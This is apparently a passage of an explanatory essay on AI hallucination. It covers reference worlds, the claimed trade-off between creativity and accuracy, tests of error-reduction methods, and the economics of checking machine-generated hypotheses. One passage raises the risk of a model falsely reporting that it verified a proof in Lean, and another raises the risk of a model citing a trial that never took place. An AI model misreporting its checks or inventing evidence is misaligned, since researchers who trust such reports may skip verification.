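Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose a helpful definition of hallucination here, which requires the evaluator to name a reference world. While the model is writing the scene, the reference world is the novel, and an error would be something that contradicts the story, such as a letter from a character who died two chapters earlier. When the novelist asks whether the letter is real, the same text is judged against the actual world.

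A novelist may also want parts of the scene to match history. If Lovelace answers the letter by telephone, more than thirty years before Alexander Graham Bell patented one, most historical novelists would want to fix the anachronism. If the novelist asked for a scene built around one of Babbage's real letters, an invented letter is an error. A model that can't recall or look up a suitable letter should explain this and leave a gap for the novelist to fill.

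A user may also assume the letter exists and ask, for example, which archive holds it. The model then has to correct the premise before it can help. OpenAI's August 2026 revision addresses this kind of situation.

The invented letter also stays in the conversation, and the model may later treat it as fact, much as models in HalluHard repeated their own faulty citations. If the novelist asks for a factual biography of Lovelace an hour later, the burned draft could appear in it. Labelling the letter as invented when the model first writes it would take one line and make this mistake easier for both the model and the novelist to avoid.

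The novelist's main protection here, and nearly the only one, is being able to get a straight answer on request. Anthropic makes a similar point about tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context is clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot's predictive power. Users need the same option in role-play. A model that a user has asked to play an archivist who insists that a letter is genuine can keep insisting within the game. But if the user asks whether they can cite the letter in an essay, the model should drop the role.

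### The claimed trade-off between creativity and accuracy

Training a model to make fewer factual errors might make it less inventive, even if everyone agrees on when invention is welcome. Mohsin and colleagues argue that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" because both depend on how far a model departs from the most likely text.

Their main example is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. A model gives every possible next word $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

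$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring words, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model gives the right date of a battle a 70% chance and three wrong dates 10% each. At $T = 0.5$ the chance of the right date rises to 94%, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 47%. Mohsin and colleagues report that, in practice, text is repetitive but accurate at low temperatures and varied but frequently hallucinated at high ones.

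Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it improves accuracy only when the most probable answer is right. If a model gives a wrong date 40% probability and the right one 30%, a temperature close to zero makes it answer with the wrong date almost every time. Developers can also choose a different temperature for each task, so the setting used for a poem doesn't have to affect the answer to a question about a battle.

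Mohsin and colleagues also state the trade-off as an equation. If $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ its creativity, $\alpha$ the weight given to creativity and $\kappa$ the model's total capacity, then

$$A + \alpha C = \kappa.$$

The equation implies that any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy because it assumes that each model has a fixed capacity and uses all of it on these two competing aims. Mohsin and colleagues don't derive this assumption from anything more basic. If a model could use less than its full capacity, so that $A + \alpha C \le \kappa$, better training could improve both accuracy and creativity. A newer model might also have a larger capacity $\kappa$.

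They do cite some evidence. Models fine-tuned for factuality become worse at predicting the text of open-ended creative tasks, and models optimised for storytelling make more factual errors. This suggests that some existing training methods have side effects, but doesn't establish that every method must. How well a model predicts creative text is also an indirect measure of its creativity.

Mohsin and colleagues' discussion of uncertainty gives a good reason to think that creativity and error are distinct. A model can be uncertain about the next word because it lacks knowledge or because many words would do. After "Charles Babbage was born in", only one year is correct, so a model that spreads its probability over several years lacks knowledge. After "The stranger's name was", hundreds of names would suit the story, and an unlikely choice isn't an error. Mohsin and colleagues accept that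 variety in the second case doesn't sacrifice correctness. They object that models have no explicit mechanism for telling the two cases apart, so a single high temperature encourages invention in both. This practical problem is much less serious when the request makes clear whether the user wants a story or a date.

They also take from earlier work the bolder claim that improvisation requires hallucination. The argument is that a model producing only what its training text supports would never hallucinate but would never write anything new either. If hallucination means factual error, such a model would still hallucinate, because by their own account 2% to 3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false, and the model would repeat them. A model does have to go beyond its training text to write something new, but it doesn't have to make factual errors. A sum that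 nobody has written down before can be correct, and a new poem may not assert anything.

Factual errors usually aren't very original. When a chatbot invents a birthday or a dissertation title, the result resembles thousands of real ones, which is why people believe it. Stopping a model from inventing birthdays would not obviously make it worse at writing fiction.

### Testing whether error reduction costs creativity

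Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested the question more directly. (This is a different group from the Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla who used undecidable problems to argue that models will always hallucinate.) They expected that methods for reducing hallucination would generally make models less creative, and they tried three:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
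- DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes how the model picks each word. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one can read off a prediction partway up. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one, which favours words that gain support as the text moves through the layers.
- Retrieval-augmented generation here added three passages to the prompt from a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

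Creativity can be divided into two kinds of thinking, a distinction that comes from the psychologist J. P. Guilford. Convergent thinking finds a correct solution within set limits, and divergent thinking produces different ideas. An architect needs convergent thinking to fit a house onto a narrow plot, and divergent thinking to come up with ten quite different houses.

They measured both on two benchmarks. One of these, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and makes the problems harder by banning up to five techniques. The convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test without using a banned technique. The divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of the human solutions, so a program with four techniques, one of them new, scores 25%.

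In CS4, a test of story writing, a model revises a basic story by GPT-4 to meet between 7 and 39 requirements. The convergent score multiplies the revised story's coherence by the share of requirements it meets. The divergent score measures how rarely the story repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

The table gives the relative change in divergent scores compared with the same model without the method. A 5% rise from a score of 20%, for example, would bring it to 21%.

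| Method | Programs (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for the smallest Llama model, +2% to +4% for two mid-sized models, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for two Llama models, about +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for the smallest Llama model, −3% to −2% for the other two |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

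Convergent scores barely changed, so Chain of Verification made the models' output more varied without making it less correct, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The experiment didn't measure hallucination, which is a serious limitation. The three methods have reduced errors in other studies, but nobody knows how much they did so here, or whether the method that removed the most errors also reduced variety the most. The programs and stories are also not factual answers, and Banerjee and colleagues describe them as only a proxy for scientific hypotheses.

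The divergent scores are also a crude measure of creativity. NeoCoder's score doesn't require the program to work, so a useless program with unusual techniques can score well. CS4's score rewards varied wording, even if the story's plot is stale. Chain of Verification also lets the model revise its first draft, and the researchers didn't test whether the gain came from the checking questions or the extra attempt. Retrieval may have made little difference because the tutorials didn't match the problems, which the benchmark presents as short stories.

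A follow-up experiment gives better evidence on whether more variety must mean less correctness. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to write an unusual program. The early layers predicted this best, which may explain why DoLa reduces variety, since it subtracts an early layer's prediction. When the researchers amplified the five layers most closely linked to unusual programs and suppressed the five least linked, divergent scores rose in the Llama and Qwen models while convergent scores held steady. So, at least for code, variety could increase without a loss of correctness. Each model needed its own classifier, since one trained on Llama's programs didn't help Qwen.

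This is fairly weak evidence against a fixed trade-off, because the changes are small and the models had at most 70 billion parameters. But it does count against the assumption that every method of reducing errors makes a model duller. A company that wants a more accurate model for fiction writers can test each method for side effects before choosing one.

### Guessing when a checker is cheap and reliable

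In research, false ideas can be useful even to people who care only about the truth. A mathematician may try twenty approaches to a proof and throw away nineteen. Those nineteen do little harm as long as the mathematician recognises that they fail and doesn't publish them.

A simple model shows when this works. Suppose each candidate costs $g$ to generate and $v$ to check, and has a probability $q$ of being right. If the checker never makes a mistake, the expected cost of finding one right answer is

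$$\frac{g + v}{q}.$$

If one candidate in a thousand is right, and each candidate costs a dollar to generate and a dollar to check, a right answer costs $2,000 on average. A model that is wrong 99.9% of the time can still be worth the money, because the checker rejects every false candidate.

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal, because mathematicians and models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model can make many false starts, but none can remain in a finished Lean proof, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

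The checker's reliability matters as much as the effort of running it. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of false candidates, and one candidate in a thousand is right. Then about ten false candidates will pass for every right one, so about nine in ten of the results that pass will be wrong. The automatic judges that grade summaries make more mistakes than that, and a program's tests can too, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. When a checker makes mistakes, the model's own accuracy matters again. With the same 1% error rate, if one candidate in ten were right, about 92% of those that passed would be right.

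A model that suggests a lemma (a smaller result on the way to a proof) is offering a conjecture. But if it adds that the lemma is a known theorem, or that it has verified the proof in Lean when it hasn't, that is a factual claim, and it may lead a researcher to skip the check. Reports about what has and hasn't passed a check should meet the same standard as any other factual answer.

### Hypotheses that need a laboratory

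In biology or chemistry, testing an idea may take months of work. If a test costs $5,000 and one hypothesis in a thousand is right, each success costs about $5 million. Raising the share of right hypotheses to one in a hundred would save about $4.5 million per success, compared with $1,800 in the mathematical example. Accurate guesses are therefore worth far more to a laboratory than to a mathematician with Lean.

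If models make hypotheses easier to produce but no easier to test, untested ideas will pile up, and the speed of testing will limit how much researchers learn. A growing backlog doesn't mean the hypotheses are bad, since a laboratory can also fall behind because it has more good ideas than it can test.

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and a model gives it 200, of which 10 are right. If the scientists choose at random, they will find one right hypothesis a year on average, the same as if the model had given them only 20 of the same quality. If the model can rank its hypotheses well enough to put five of the right ones in the top 20, they will find five. Most of the value of the extra hypotheses depends on whether the model's confidence separates good ones from bad ones. A model needs this same ability to abstain appropriately, and a hypothesis is more useful to the laboratory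 when it comes with a faithful statement of doubt.

The evidence cited for a hypothesis should meet a stricter standard of accuracy than the hypothesis itself. A model might suggest that a blood pressure drug could slow a kidney disease, and cite a trial in mice. Scientists who test the suggestion learn something even if it is false. But if the trial never took place, they chose that test over 180 other possible tests for a bad reason, which a minute spent looking up the reference would have revealed.

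People who call hallucination a feature sometimes point to protein design, where scientists used the word for a method that worked. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues started with random sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They used a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and repeatedly altered each sequence until the network predicted a well-defined shape. The resulting proteins didn't resemble the natural ones in the network's training data.

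This is "hallucination" in another sense, because the network was designing new proteins rather than answering questions, and nobody claimed that the proteins already existed. The prediction that each sequence would fold into a particular shape could still be false, so the team made 129 of the proteins in bacteria and tested them. Measurements for 27 were consistent with the predicted shapes. The team worked out the detailed structures of three, which all closely matched the designs.
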